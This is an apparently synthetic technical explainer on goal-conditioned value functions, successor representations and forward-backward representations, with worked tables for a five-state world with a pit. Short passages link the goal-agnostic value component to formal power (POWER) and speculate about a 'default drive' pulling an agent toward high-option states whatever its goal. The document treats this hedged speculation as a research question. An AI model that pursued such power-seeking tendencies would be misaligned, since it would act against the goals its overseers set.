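# What goal-conditioned value functions share across goals, and how it relates to formal power

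## Values, goals and the part that does not depend on the goal

A goal-conditioned value function, usually a neural network, estimates how well an agent can reach a given goal from a given situation. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, train such functions so that one agent can pursue many goals. Part of what the function represents is specific to the goal, such as that a robot on its way to the kitchen should turn left at the end of the hall. Another part holds for almost any goal. For example, a robot at the bottom of a stairwell is badly placed to reach the kitchen, the bedroom and most other rooms. This shared part resembles what several formal theories call power, roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. How close the resemblance is, and whether it affects what a trained agent does, depends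 on the exact definitions.

### States, rewards and values

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent is in some state, the situation it faces, and chooses an action. The action takes it to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and the agent receives a number, called a reward, for being there. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might include its position and battery charge, the actions might be turns of its wheels, and the reward might be 1 for every patch of clean floor. Theorists usually assume that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, and they call the resulting model a Markov decision process.

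The agent's objective is the whole stream of rewards, with later ones counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it two roles. A γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the agent runs for ever, provided the rewards themselves are bounded. It also favours speed: at γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that everything stops at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.9 would then expect to last about ten steps.

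The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. A state with no reward can still have a high value. For example, a corridor may give no reward but lead to a room that gives a large one. The value of a state equals the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states when chance is involved. This recursion lets the agent learn values from experience. After each step, the agent adds the reward it just received to the discounted estimate for the state it has reached, and moves its old estimate toward that sum. The difference between the sum and the old estimate is the temporal-difference error.

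Many modern systems split the work between an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, a learned value function that scores them. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the critic as supplying the temporal-difference error, which the actor uses to improve its policy. Researchers write V(s) for the value of a state s, and Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s.

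### One world, many goals

An ordinary value function is defined for a single reward function, so an agent that must reach many places would need a separate one for each. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, proposed one function V(s,g) that takes the goal g as a second input and estimates the long-term reward from state s when g is the goal. In the simplest case, the goals are states, and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

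*Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this setting from multi-task learning, in which each task can have its own dynamics as well as its own rewards. With many goals in one world, only the reward changes. The values for different goals have something in common because the walls, doors and drops stay in the same places.

Recent work keeps essentially the same definition. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) describes a critic Q(s,a,g) as the expected return from taking action a in state s while pursuing goal g, then following the current policy. Training adjusts the actor to maximise the critic's output. A goal in this study specifies less than a state does (only an agent's coordinates on a plane, for example), so many states can satisfy one goal.

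The critic just described evaluates whatever policy the actor has at that moment. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, instead define the goal-dependent value using the optimal policy for reaching each goal, so the policy changes with the goal. The two definitions agree if training makes the actor optimal for every goal. Until then, the critic's values depend on the actor's skill as well as on the environment.

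### Four cells and a pit

We can compute every optimal value by hand in a very small world. Four cells, A, B, C and D, lie in a row. At each step the agent can stay or move to an adjacent cell. From D it can also enter a pit, P, which has no exit.

A – B – C – D → P

Any of the five states can be the goal. The score of goal g from state s is

V(s,g) = γ^(d−1)

where d is the smallest number of steps from s to g. The score is 1 if the agent is already at g, and 0 if it can never get there. The exponent is d − 1, and not d, because the reward comes with the very step that reaches the goal, so a goal one step away suffers no discount. The payment rule in Serris and colleagues produces the same numbers. It pays 1 the first time a step ends at the goal and nothing afterwards, and an agent that starts at the goal collects the 1 by staying there for a step.

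At γ = 0.9 the scores are as follows.

| From state | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Goal D | Goal P | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.888 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.942 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.960 |
| D | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |
| Column average | 0.742 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.742 | 0.888 | 0.786 |

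The column for goal D shows the recursion. The score from A, three steps away, is 0.81, which is 0.9 times the score of 0.9 from B. Schaul and colleagues also arrange values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, then learn factorizations that compress it.

The row averages, which average V(s,g) over goals for each state, are the goal-agnostic component of this value function. Here every goal has the same weight, one fifth, but in general the weights come from a probability distribution over goals called the goal prior. Cell C has the highest average because no goal is more than two steps from it, while an agent at A is far from D and P. These differences are small compared with the drop from any of the cells to the pit, because an agent in P can achieve only the goal of being in P.

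By column average, the pit is also the easiest goal in the table. Schaul and colleagues point out that a value function can be symmetric in a reversible environment, with the same score from s to g as from g to s, as it is in the table's block for A to D. P breaks this symmetry because an agent can get from A to P, with a score of 0.729, but can never come back. In a fully reversible world with equal weights, the good states would also be the easy goals, but irreversible steps make the two differ.

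The ranking of states stays the same if the agent is rewarded for every step it spends at the goal, as in Blier and colleagues, instead of only once. At γ = 0.9, a goal is then worth 10 to an agent already there and 9 to an agent one step away. Each entry is nine times the entry in the table, plus 1 where the state is the goal. This happens once in each row, so every row average becomes nine times the old average plus 0.2, which preserves the order of the states.

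### Splitting the table

Statisticians have a standard method, two-way analysis of variance, for separating what the rows of a table contribute from what the columns contribute. It divides each entry into four parts:

V(s,g) = overall mean + state term + goal term + interaction

The overall mean is the average of all 25 entries, 0.786. The state term is the row average minus the overall mean, and the goal term is the column average minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains after subtracting these three from V(s,g), and it averages to zero over every row and column. Averaging V(s,g) over goals therefore removes the interaction and the goal term, leaving the state term plus the overall mean. So the state term is the goal-agnostic component, up to that constant.

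For goal A the four parts are:

| From state | V(s,A) | Overall mean | State term | Goal term | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.786 | +0.101 | −0.044 | +0.157 |
| B | 1 | 0.786 | +0.156 | −0.044 | +0.102 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.786 | +0.174 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| D | 0.81 | 0.786 | +0.156 | −0.044 | −0.088 |
| P | 0 | 0.786 | −0.586 | −0.044 | −0.156 |

When an agent with a fixed goal compares states, the overall mean and the goal term are the same for every state, so they cancel. Only the state term and the interaction can therefore affect which state it chooses.

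Suppose the agent is at C and its goal is A. In a world without chance, the best action leads to the neighbouring state with the highest V(s′,g). *HIQL* (2023), a method for learning goal-reaching from recorded data, relies on this relation in one of its proofs. With the scoring used here, the goal and its neighbours all score 1, so next to the goal the reward on arrival has to break the tie. Moving from C to B raises the score from 0.9 to 1. The state term falls by 0.018 because B is a slightly worse place in general, but the interaction rises by 0.118. The interaction contains the information about where this particular goal lies.

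At D, with A still the goal, the split between the state term and the interaction is quite different. Entering the pit would cut the score from 0.81 to 0, and the state term accounts for 0.742 of that loss. The pit is therefore a bad move for this goal almost entirely because it is a bad move in general. If the goal is P itself, the state term still falls by 0.742, but the interaction rises by the same amount. The two changes cancel, and the reward on arrival makes entering the pit the best action.

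The state term accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation in the table (measured by squared deviations from the overall mean), the interaction for 28 per cent and the goal term for 2 per cent. Most of the state term's share comes from the pit. Without the bottom row (keeping P as a goal but not as a starting place), that share drops to about 10 per cent, and the interaction becomes the largest part, at nearly two thirds. A large state term can therefore result from a trap, even if no ordinary place is much better than the others.

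### What the state term measures, what it depends on and whether it matters

In the example, the state term looks like a count of options, with nearby options counting for more. Blier and colleagues make this reading somewhat more precise. Under their reward rule, the sum of optimal values over all goals reflects how many distinct states the agent can reach, weighted by probability and discounted by time. They consider two extremes. If actions have no effect and the agent moves to a random state at each step, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. If the agent can always move directly to any other state it chooses, the sum grows with the number of states and has no upper limit in a continuous world; for five states it is 46. In the small world, the row for C adds up to 44.2 under this rule, close to the maximum of 46, while the row for P adds up to 10, the same as when actions have no effect.

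This resembles power. Turner and co-authors' formal measure, POWER, is also based on an average of the best achievable value, but it averages over reward functions, not only over single goal states. This similarity does not show that the two quantities are equal, or even that they rank states in the same order.

The state term depends on the goal prior, the discount factor and, perhaps most of all, the policy. The row averages give each goal the same weight, and a different prior would change them. If A were always the goal, the average would be the column for A, where A and B tie for first place and C comes behind them. The discount factor affects every score that involves a journey of more than one step. The same five states can have a large shared part or none at all, depending on whether the agent's behaviour changes with its goal. Blier and colleagues note that under a single fixed policy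 that ignores the goal, the values sum to 1/(1 − γ) from every starting state, because the agent has to be somewhere at each step. All the row averages are then equal and the state term is zero, with or without the pit.

The state term cannot lead an agent astray when its values are exact and its goal is clear, since the four parts add up to the true score and the agent takes a shortest path. Learned critics, however, are not exact. Serris and colleagues observe that training becomes difficult when differences in value are small relative to the critic's errors, as happens when the reward lies far in the future. At γ = 0.9, two states that are 50 and 51 steps from a goal differ in score by less than 0.001, so an ordinary error could hide where such a goal lies. An agent might also receive a garbled goal, or none.

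If the agent then acted on the state term alone, it would walk to C from any other cell and stay there. That would be a default drive, a tendency to move toward certain states whatever its goal, or even without one. The table shows only where such a drive would lead in this world. Experiments on trained agents are needed to find out whether training produces one.

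## Predicting where an agent will go, from 1993

Research on reward-free prediction began with an agent that follows a single policy, whatever its goal. In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) proposed representing each state by the states that tend to follow it. To generalise, a learner has to treat some states as alike, and Dayan argued that their similarity depends on how similar their successors are. For example, two spots on either side of a wall may be a metre apart but lead to quite different places.

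In *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context*, Gershman, Moore and colleagues credit Dayan with introducing the successor representation to reinforcement learning. Mathematicians already knew of a closely related object, the fundamental matrix of a Markov chain.

### A table of expected visits

When there are finitely many states, the successor representation is a table M with a row for each starting state and a column for each state the agent may visit. The entry M(s,s′) is the occupancy of s′, the expected discounted time that an agent starting in s spends there under its policy. Being in s′ counts 1 now, γ after one step, γ² after two steps, and so on.

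Suppose the agent in the five-state world always moves right, so it walks into the pit from any cell and stays there. At γ = 0.9, its table is as follows.

| From state | A | B | C | D | Pit | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 6.561 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.29 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Pit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

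The rows obey the same kind of recursion as values do:

M = I + γPM

Here P is the table of one-step transition probabilities under the policy (not the pit), and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The I term counts the current step, which the agent spends in its starting state. The other term averages the rows of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and discounts the result by one step. For example, the row for A is 1 in column A plus 0.9 times the row for B.

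To get values from the table, write the reward for each state in a column R and multiply:

V = MR

The value is the sum of each state's reward times the discounted time the agent spends there. If C gives a reward of 2 and the pit gives −1, the value of A is 2 × 0.81 − 6.561 = −4.941. If the reward at C then rises to 5, the value of A becomes −2.511, with no new learning needed. MR adds up the same rewards as the return, but groups them by state instead of by time. This works for any reward because the occupancies depend only on the environment and the policy.

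These are the values of always moving right, even if that policy is poor for the given reward. With a reward of 1 at A and 0 elsewhere, the table gives B a value of 0, although A is next to B.

### Learning the table without rewards

Each column of M is the value function for a reward of 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, so an agent can learn all the columns at once by temporal-difference learning. After a step from s to s′, it updates the row for s. For each column j, it computes γM(s′,j), adds 1 if j is s, and moves M(s,j) part of the way toward the result.

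Suppose the table starts with zeros and each update moves an entry a tenth of the way to its target. The first step from C to D raises M(C,C) to 0.1 and changes nothing else. A step from D into the pit then raises M(D,D) to 0.1. The next time the agent goes from C to D, M(C,D) rises to 0.009, a tenth of 0.9 × 0.1. In this way, estimates spread backwards through the table one step at a time. Blier and colleagues prove that a full update of every row multiplies the error by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to M.

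An agent can learn M without any reward from the environment. An ordinary value learner whose estimates start at zero learns nothing until it first meets a reward, but an agent that learns M learns from every step. In a small table, learning M saves no experience if the rewards are there from the start, because each column is a separate problem. Blier and colleagues show that learning M and multiplying by R then gives the same values as learning V directly. Learning M helps when the reward arrives later or changes, or when a neural network generalises from one target state to another.

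In a continuous world, the table becomes a successor measure, which assigns to every region of the state space the discounted time the agent is expected to spend there. A straightforward learner would pick a target state at random and wait to reach it, but this fails because the chance of hitting an exact point is usually zero. Blier and colleagues avoid the problem by using the one target the agent has always just reached, the state it is in. They compute that target's contribution exactly and use random targets only for the rest of the update. Their network learns a density, the occupancy of a state relative to how common the state is in the training data.

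### Why the rows have equal totals

The row totals in the table are all 10. Since the agent is always somewhere, step t adds γᵗ to one column or another, and the total is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

from any starting state. Another way to see this is to set the reward to 1 everywhere. MR then adds up the rows, and an agent that receives 1 at every step obviously does equally well from anywhere.

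A uniform average over the five goals is therefore 2 in every state, including the pit, so the table has no goal-agnostic component of this kind. All the variation is in the goal term and the interaction. The column averages, which range from 0.2 for A to 8.19 for the pit, reflect where this policy takes the agent and don't measure where the agent could go.

The result depends on weighting all the goals equally. If the pit is not a goal and the other four goals have equal weight, the averages become 0.860 for A, 0.678 for B, 0.475 for C, 0.25 for D and 0 for the pit. In general, a weighted average over goals is the value of a reward function equal to the weights, and only a constant reward is sure to give every state the same value. (Researchers began studying how to choose the weights in 2021.) The densities that Blier and colleagues learn have the same average in every state, 1/(1 − γ),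 when the goals are drawn from the training data, even if the data cover some regions much more heavily than others.

It also depends on M being accurate. In one of their convergence proofs, Blier and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from experience, starting with zeros. If the agent has never left a state, its estimated future is empty and its row total is 1 instead of 10. A learned table can therefore appear to favour some states in general only because the agent has visited them more often. Such differences should fade with more data, so they are poor evidence of a real shared component.

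### When an episode can end

Row totals can also differ in a perfectly accurate table, if the future can stop. Training environments often end an episode when, for instance, a simulated robot falls over. Suppose that entering the pit ends the episode and that nothing counts afterwards. The pit's column disappears, and the row totals for the agent that always moves right become:

| From state | Steps before the end | Row total |
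|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.439 |
| B | 3 | 2.71 |
| C | 2 | 1.9 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

Each total is the discounted remaining lifetime. If the episode lasts T more steps, the total is (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), averaged over the possible values of T if T is random. T is a hitting time, the time taken to reach a certain state. Hitting times come up again with the learned travel times of 2022 and later. Each total is also exactly four times the average computed without the pit as a goal. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the pit ends the episode or counts for nothing.

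A single policy can have a goal-agnostic component, but that component ranks states by survival. Cell A ranks first because it is farthest from the pit. With a separate optimal policy for each goal, C ranked first and A ranked last of the four cells.

The survival ranking also depends on the policy as much as on the cell. If the agent always stayed where it was, all four cells, including D, would have a total of 10. D scores 1 in the table because this agent is about to walk off the edge, even though it could stay put. A large shared part in a learned value function might therefore reflect only how soon the current policy tends to end the episode, not how much the agent could achieve.

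### A policy for each goal

When each goal has its own policy, an agent at D can head straight for goal A. The value of that goal is then 7.29 under the reward rule of Blier and colleagues, which gives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. The corresponding entry in the table for moving right is 0. A single policy divides ten discounted steps among all the states, so more time in one means less in another. With one policy per goal, the agent has ten discounted steps for each goal. This is why the totals over goals could reach 44.2 at C but remain at 10 in the pit, where the agent has no choices.

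The total can even be infinite. In one example from Blier and colleagues, the states are strings of zeros and ones, and the two actions add a 0 or a 1 at the end. After k steps the agent could be in any of 2ᵏ states, each of which is worth γᵏ as a goal, so together they contribute (2γ)ᵏ to the total. At γ = 0.4 the total is 5, compared with 1.67 for any single policy. The total is infinite for any γ of one half or more. At γ = 0.9, the states ten steps ahead alone contribute about 357. Blier and colleagues construct a similar case with continuous states in a square.

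In such a world, an unweighted total over goals is infinite for every state, so it cannot rank them. Weights that add up to 1 give a finite average, but the ranking then depends on the weights. Infinite totals also complicate the mathematics of learning. In continuous spaces, the recursion for goal-dependent values has more than one solution. Blier and colleagues choose the smallest, which is also the limit of the solutions for longer and longer finite horizons. A fixed policy, by contrast, has exactly one successor measure, and its total is finite.

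Goal-dependent values also can't be added together, unlike the values in a fixed policy's table. From C, an agent can earn 8.1 if A is the goal and 8.1 if the pit is the goal. If both states give a reward of 1, it can still earn at most 8.1, because it has to go one way or the other. Blier and colleagues stress that goal-dependent values don't provide a way to handle such dense rewards, meaning rewards spread over many states. V(s,g) therefore covers the best policy for each goal taken singly, whereas M covers every reward under one fixed policy.

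### Policies for rewards nobody has set yet

Later methods try to combine these strengths by learning the occupancies of many policies at once. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) points out that one could, in principle, list all possible rewards up to some precision and learn an optimal policy for each. A practical method has to use the relations between tasks, since learning to go from a to c overlaps with learning to go from a to b and from b to c.

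Successor features do this by describing each state s with a short list of d numerical features, φ(s), such as a robot's speed, height and tilt. The agent learns ψ, the expected discounted future sum of these features. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, its value is the same weighted sum of the entries of ψ. To get more than one policy, the agent learns a version of ψ for each weight vector z, along with a policy that is best for those weights. Given a new reward, the agent fits weights to it by linear regression and uses the matching policy. That policy is optimal if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, but it is hard to choose features that make this true for useful rewards.

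Forward-backward representations, or FB, learn the features and the predictions together. As before, there is a policy for each vector z of d numbers. A forward network F takes a state, an action and z, and a backward network B takes a state that the agent might reach. Each gives d numbers, and training fits them so that

density of s′ ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s′)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The density is the occupancy of s′ under policy z divided by the frequency of s′ in the data. Touati and colleagues start counting at the next state, which changes the recursion to M = P + γPM but leaves the totals at 1/(1 − γ) if episodes never end. Training needs only recorded steps, other states drawn from the same data, and random choices of z.

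The method turns a reward r into a policy as follows.

1. Average r(s)B(s) over states in the data. The result is a vector, z_r. For the task of reaching a single state g, B(g) serves directly.
2. Use z_r as the input to F.
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest F(s,a,z_r) · z_r.

The value of an action is reward times occupancy, summed over states. Under policy z, FB gives that sum as F(s,a,z) · z_r. When z = z_r, the sum becomes F(s,a,z_r) · z_r, which is the quantity the policy maximises at every step. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own true value function, which makes it optimal. Touati and colleagues state this as a theorem for any reward, provided the factorization is exact.

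FB therefore contains both averages compared in this section. With z fixed, averaging the density over target states from the data gives 1/(1 − γ) for every state and action. If z changes with the goal, F(s,a,B(g)) · B(g) gives the optimal value for each goal, up to a scale factor for that goal, and its average over goals can differ between states, as in the five-state world. Anyone looking for a goal-agnostic component in such a network therefore has to vary the policy with the goal.

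### What a small number of features can represent

In practice the factorization is not exact. With d numbers per state, FB guarantees optimal policies only for a d-dimensional family of rewards, as successor features do. For the fixed-policy version, Blier and colleagues show that a compressed table keeps the reward patterns with the largest eigenvalues. A pattern's eigenvalue is the factor by which the table multiplies it. For a random walk on a ring of 20 cells at γ = 0.99, their formula gives a largest eigenvalue of 100, followed by 17.1, 5.0 and smaller values down to 0.5. The largest belongs to the constant reward and equals the row total, 1/(1 − γ), which is the same for every state. The next ones belong to patterns that vary slowly around the ring. A small d preserves these and loses fine detail, such as a checkerboard of rewards.

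Broad patterns may be enough for reaching goals. Touati and colleagues note that on a ring of any size, two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's position, yield optimal policies for reaching every cell, whereas the obvious method needs one feature per cell. In a maze, the coordinates x and y are a worse choice, although they describe the agent's position completely. A weighted sum of x and y always increases in one direction, so it cannot be highest at a goal in the middle.

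*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the features that give the best expected performance on future tasks. The same features are best whether the tasks use random goal states, random dense rewards, or a few rewards scattered over random states. They are the reward patterns for which the choice of action matters most, relative to the size of the reward. A constant reward is useless as a feature because it makes every action equally good, so good features for control leave out exactly the part of M that is the same in every state. The proof assumes policies that stay close to a reference policy, and the paper gives no algorithm for learning the ideal features.

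### Zero-shot reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

These methods aim for zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent first trains without rewards and should then perform well on any reward as soon as someone specifies it. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rules out further training and planning once the reward is known. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also excludes methods that only learn to reach goal states, because they have no principled way to handle dense rewards. It names universal successor features (the version with a policy for each z) and FB as the state of the art.

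Touati and colleagues still provide the broadest comparison among these sources. They tested FB and ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks, all in deterministic environments: reaching goals in a maze, and making simulated walkers, cheetahs and four-legged robots stand, run, jump or flip. All the methods learned from existing recordings except APS, a kind of successor features that had to train on data it collected itself. For most tasks, the methods were given 10,000 example states with their rewards. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional algorithm, TD3, separately for each task on the same recordings with the rewards included. FB reached 81 per cent of TD3's performance on average, and 85 per cent on the recordings from one exploration method. The best successor features, which came from the slowly varying patterns described above, reached 74 per cent.

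*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still ranks FB ahead of successor features, but based on these same tests. Newer experiments show how much FB's results depend on the setting. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), plain FB averaged 126 on four walker tasks and 21 on four cheetah tasks. With the paper's changes to the representation and the policy, the averages rose to 396 and 237. The gain was smaller for the four-legged robot, from about 291 to 398, and on one robot-arm task plain FB scored slightly higher, with 23 compared to 21. These raw scores come from a study that promotes a competing design, and they can't be converted into the percentages reported by Touati and colleagues. But they suggest that the earlier figure of 81 per cent does not carry over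 to every setting.

The training data may be part of the explanation. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the quality of an FB representation depends on its dimension d and on how well the training data cover the environment. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem when they applied FB to tasks with competing objectives, such as finding treasure and saving time. Unmodified FB did poorly compared with specialised methods. The researchers suspected that its exploration neglected the states that mattered for these objectives, and that the random vectors z used in training had little in common with the vectors that real preferences produce. They therefore computed z from randomly weighted mixtures of the actual objectives and added a training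 signal based on the observed rewards. The modified method outperformed the specialised ones on a standard set of tasks. Since choosing z amounts to choosing a reward, the way z is sampled in training sets a prior over rewards, even in a method that trains without them.

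## One value function for many goals, from 2002

Value functions for different goals in the same world all depend on its walls and doors. Foster and Dayan (2002), in *Structure in the Space of Value Functions*, tried to recover this shared structure from the value functions alone. Later work replaced their statistical model with neural networks, and by 2026 researchers were testing how much the description of the goal matters.

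### Fragments of a maze

Foster and Dayan used three grid mazes, with 96, 98 and 256 cells. The agent moves north, south, east or west, and a fifth of its moves go in a random direction. Any cell can be the goal. Each move has a penalty of 1, except the move that reaches the goal, which has none, and there is no discounting. A cell's optimal value is its expected total penalty, so lower values are better.

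If one compares the values for two goals in the same maze, the numbers in each room are quite different, but they jump at the same barriers. The model therefore divides the maze into a few fragments and approximates the value of cell s for goal g by

V(s,g) ≈ π₁(s)e₁(g) + π₂(s)e₂(g) + …

Here πᵢ(s) is the probability that cell s belongs to fragment i, and it is the same for every goal. The number eᵢ(g) is the typical cost of reaching g from fragment i. The true values scatter around these typical costs according to a normal distribution with a fixed variance, which makes the model a mixture of Gaussians. Training repeats three steps:

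1. Pick one of the training goals at random and take its optimal values, computed beforehand.
2. Keep the memberships πᵢ(s) fixed and find the costs eᵢ(g) that best fit this goal. This takes about ten rounds of assigning cells to fragments and recomputing the costs.
3. Move the memberships slightly toward the assignments from step 2.

The fragments followed the rooms and barriers, although the program had no map or coordinates. Most memberships ended up near 0 or 1, although nothing in the model requires this. In the smallest maze, a single goal gave nearly the same two fragments as all 96 goals. In the 98-cell maze, which has two rooms, two goals were enough for four fragments, but the result was worse when the goals were close together. A version of this maze with four times as many cells produced essentially the same fragments in fewer iterations.

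For the largest maze, Foster and Dayan used two levels of fragments. The upper level had four, which matched the maze's four rooms. The lower level had eight smaller ones, fitted to the errors that the upper level left. Using four of the 256 goals gave almost the same result as using all of them.

The memberships are the same for every goal, but they are not the goal-agnostic component. Suppose a maze has two equal rooms, and the typical cost is 5 from the room that contains the goal and 20 from the other. If half the goals are in each room, both rooms average 12.5, so neither is better in general, even though the model has learned which cells belong together. The model has a goal-agnostic component only if the average of eᵢ(g) over goals differs between fragments, and that component is the same for all cells that belong fully to one fragment.

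### Faster learning on new goals

Foster and Dayan tested whether the fragments were useful by giving them to an actor-critic. The critic's value for a cell was the sum of a number for that cell and the numbers for its fragments, and the actor's preferences had the same form. A single surprising outcome could therefore change the estimates for a whole room. Because each cell also had its own number, the critic could still eventually represent the exact value function.

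The test used the 98-cell maze, the four fragments learned from two goals, and the other 96 cells as new goals. The agent started from scratch on each goal and had 200 attempts. An untrained agent needed about 643 steps to reach the goal. An agent with the learned fragments improved faster than one with random fragments or none. Foster and Dayan show this gain in learning curves and do not give a single figure for it. They also compared the value functions learned with and without the fragments at several stages. After two attempts, information about the goal had spread further through the maze with the fragments, but after 40 attempts the two value functions were almost identical.

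In the largest maze, two levels of fragments worked better than one, and fragments learned from more goals led to faster learning.

In a final experiment, the agent kept what it had learned as it moved from one goal to the next. Its critic needed a value for every pair of cell and goal, so Foster and Dayan used the fragments to describe the goal as well. As printed, their formula for this value has four parts, one number each for the exact pair, the cell's fragment, the goal's fragment and the pair of fragments. The formula closely resembles the split into a state term, a goal term and an interaction. The number for the cell's fragment would be a coarse state term. But Foster and Dayan describe all the added parts as combinations of state and goal, so they may have meant this number to vary with the goal. The agent again learned new goals faster than an agent with only the table of cell and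 goal pairs.

### From fragments to networks

The fragment model is a dot product of two lists of numbers, π(s) for the state and e(g) for the goal. Schaul and colleagues acknowledged it as perhaps the closest forerunner of their universal value function approximators, but judged it too limited to keep values constant within each fragment. They used neural networks to compute both lists.

They compared two designs. The concatenated network takes the state and the goal together as one long input and returns a value. The two-stream network has separate parts for the state and the goal, each of which produces a short list of numbers, called an embedding. A simple operation, such as the dot product, combines the embeddings:

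V(s,g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

Either design can learn directly from known values. The two-stream design also allows a shortcut, which is to factor the table of values into a list of numbers for each row and each column, then train the state network to produce the row lists and the goal network to produce the column lists. The second step is ordinary regression, and it lets the networks handle states and goals that were not in the table. In a small world with two rooms and deadly lava, Schaul and colleagues report that the shortcut speeds up training by about ten times in their paper and by 10 to 100 times in their slides.

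The number of entries in each embedding is the rank of the factorization. The policies derived from the values were already optimal at a low rank, although the values kept improving as the rank increased. The choice of action depends only on how the values of nearby states compare, so fairly large errors in value can be harmless. With a rank of 7, the method also filled in missing entries of the table, and the policies deteriorated only gradually as more entries were removed. The method can fill in a missing entry because the state has been seen with other goals and the goal has been seen from other states, so both already have embeddings.

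New goals are harder, because their embeddings have to come from the goal network. When Schaul and colleagues trained on a random half of the goals in one room, the values for the other half were good enough to be useful. They then trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested on goals in the fourth. The agent scored 24 per cent, give or take 8, where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100. It had seen the fourth room's cells as states, though never as goals, and the two streams shared some features, so what it learned about a cell as a state could carry over to the same cell as a goal.

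The method also worked on images. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each pellet was a goal. A network was trained on separately learned values for 29 pellets, and its predictions for five other pellets resembled the values learned for them directly. Training the network from rewards, without first learning separate values for each goal, was less stable. In a two-room lava world, this approach generalised well once it had trained on about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs, but its policies did not become fully optimal.

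### Three factors in a four-room maze

One figure in the 2015 paper bears directly on what is common to all goals. Schaul and colleagues factored the values for the four-room maze at rank 3, so that

V(s,g) ≈ φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s)ψ₂(g) + φ₃(s)ψ₃(g)

They then coloured the maze by each of the three state factors. By their description, the first appears to separate the insides of rooms from the corners, and the other two together appear to encode which room a cell is in. Two numbers can label four rooms, for instance by giving each room a different combination of plus and minus signs.

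A corner is a poor starting place for most goals. In an open five-by-five room, the average distance to a cell is 2.4 steps from the centre and 4 from a corner. The first factor therefore seems to measure how good a cell is in general, and the others seem to give information about where it is. Schaul and colleagues do not draw this conclusion or explain the pattern in their 2015 paper. The explanation that follows is a derivation from standard matrix algebra.

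### Why the first factor tends to be an average

The singular value decomposition writes a table as a sum of products like the one above, each with a state factor and a goal factor. The first k products together give the best approximation, in squared error, that any k such products can give. A list of weights, one for each goal, defines a weighted sum of each row. Among lists whose squared weights add up to 1, the first goal factor is the one for which the squares of these row sums have the largest total. The first state factor is proportional to the resulting row sums.

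Now suppose that no entry in the table is negative, as when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If some of the weights are negative, removing their minus signs cannot make any row sum smaller in size, because nothing in the row cancels any more. There is therefore always a best list without negative weights. Scaled so that the weights add up to 1, the first state factor is

u(s) = w₁V(s,g₁) + w₂V(s,g₂) + …

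which is an average over goals. It has the form of a goal-agnostic component, except that the table itself picks the goal prior.

In the five-state world at γ = 0.9, the weights are nearly equal, ranging from 0.194 for the pit to 0.207 for B and C, so the first factor is almost the plain row average.

| State | Row average | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.888 | 0.889 | −0.17 |
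| B | 0.942 | 0.944 | −0.13 |
| C | 0.960 | 0.961 | −0.03 |
| D | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.11 |
| P | 0.200 | 0.194 | 0.97 |

The later state factors must be at right angles to the first, meaning their dot product with it is zero. Since the first factor's entries are all positive here, every later factor must have both positive and negative entries, so it contrasts some states with others. In the table, the second factor mainly separates the pit from the cells, and it rises steadily from A to P. In the four-room maze, the natural contrasts are between rooms, which would explain the other two factors in the figure.

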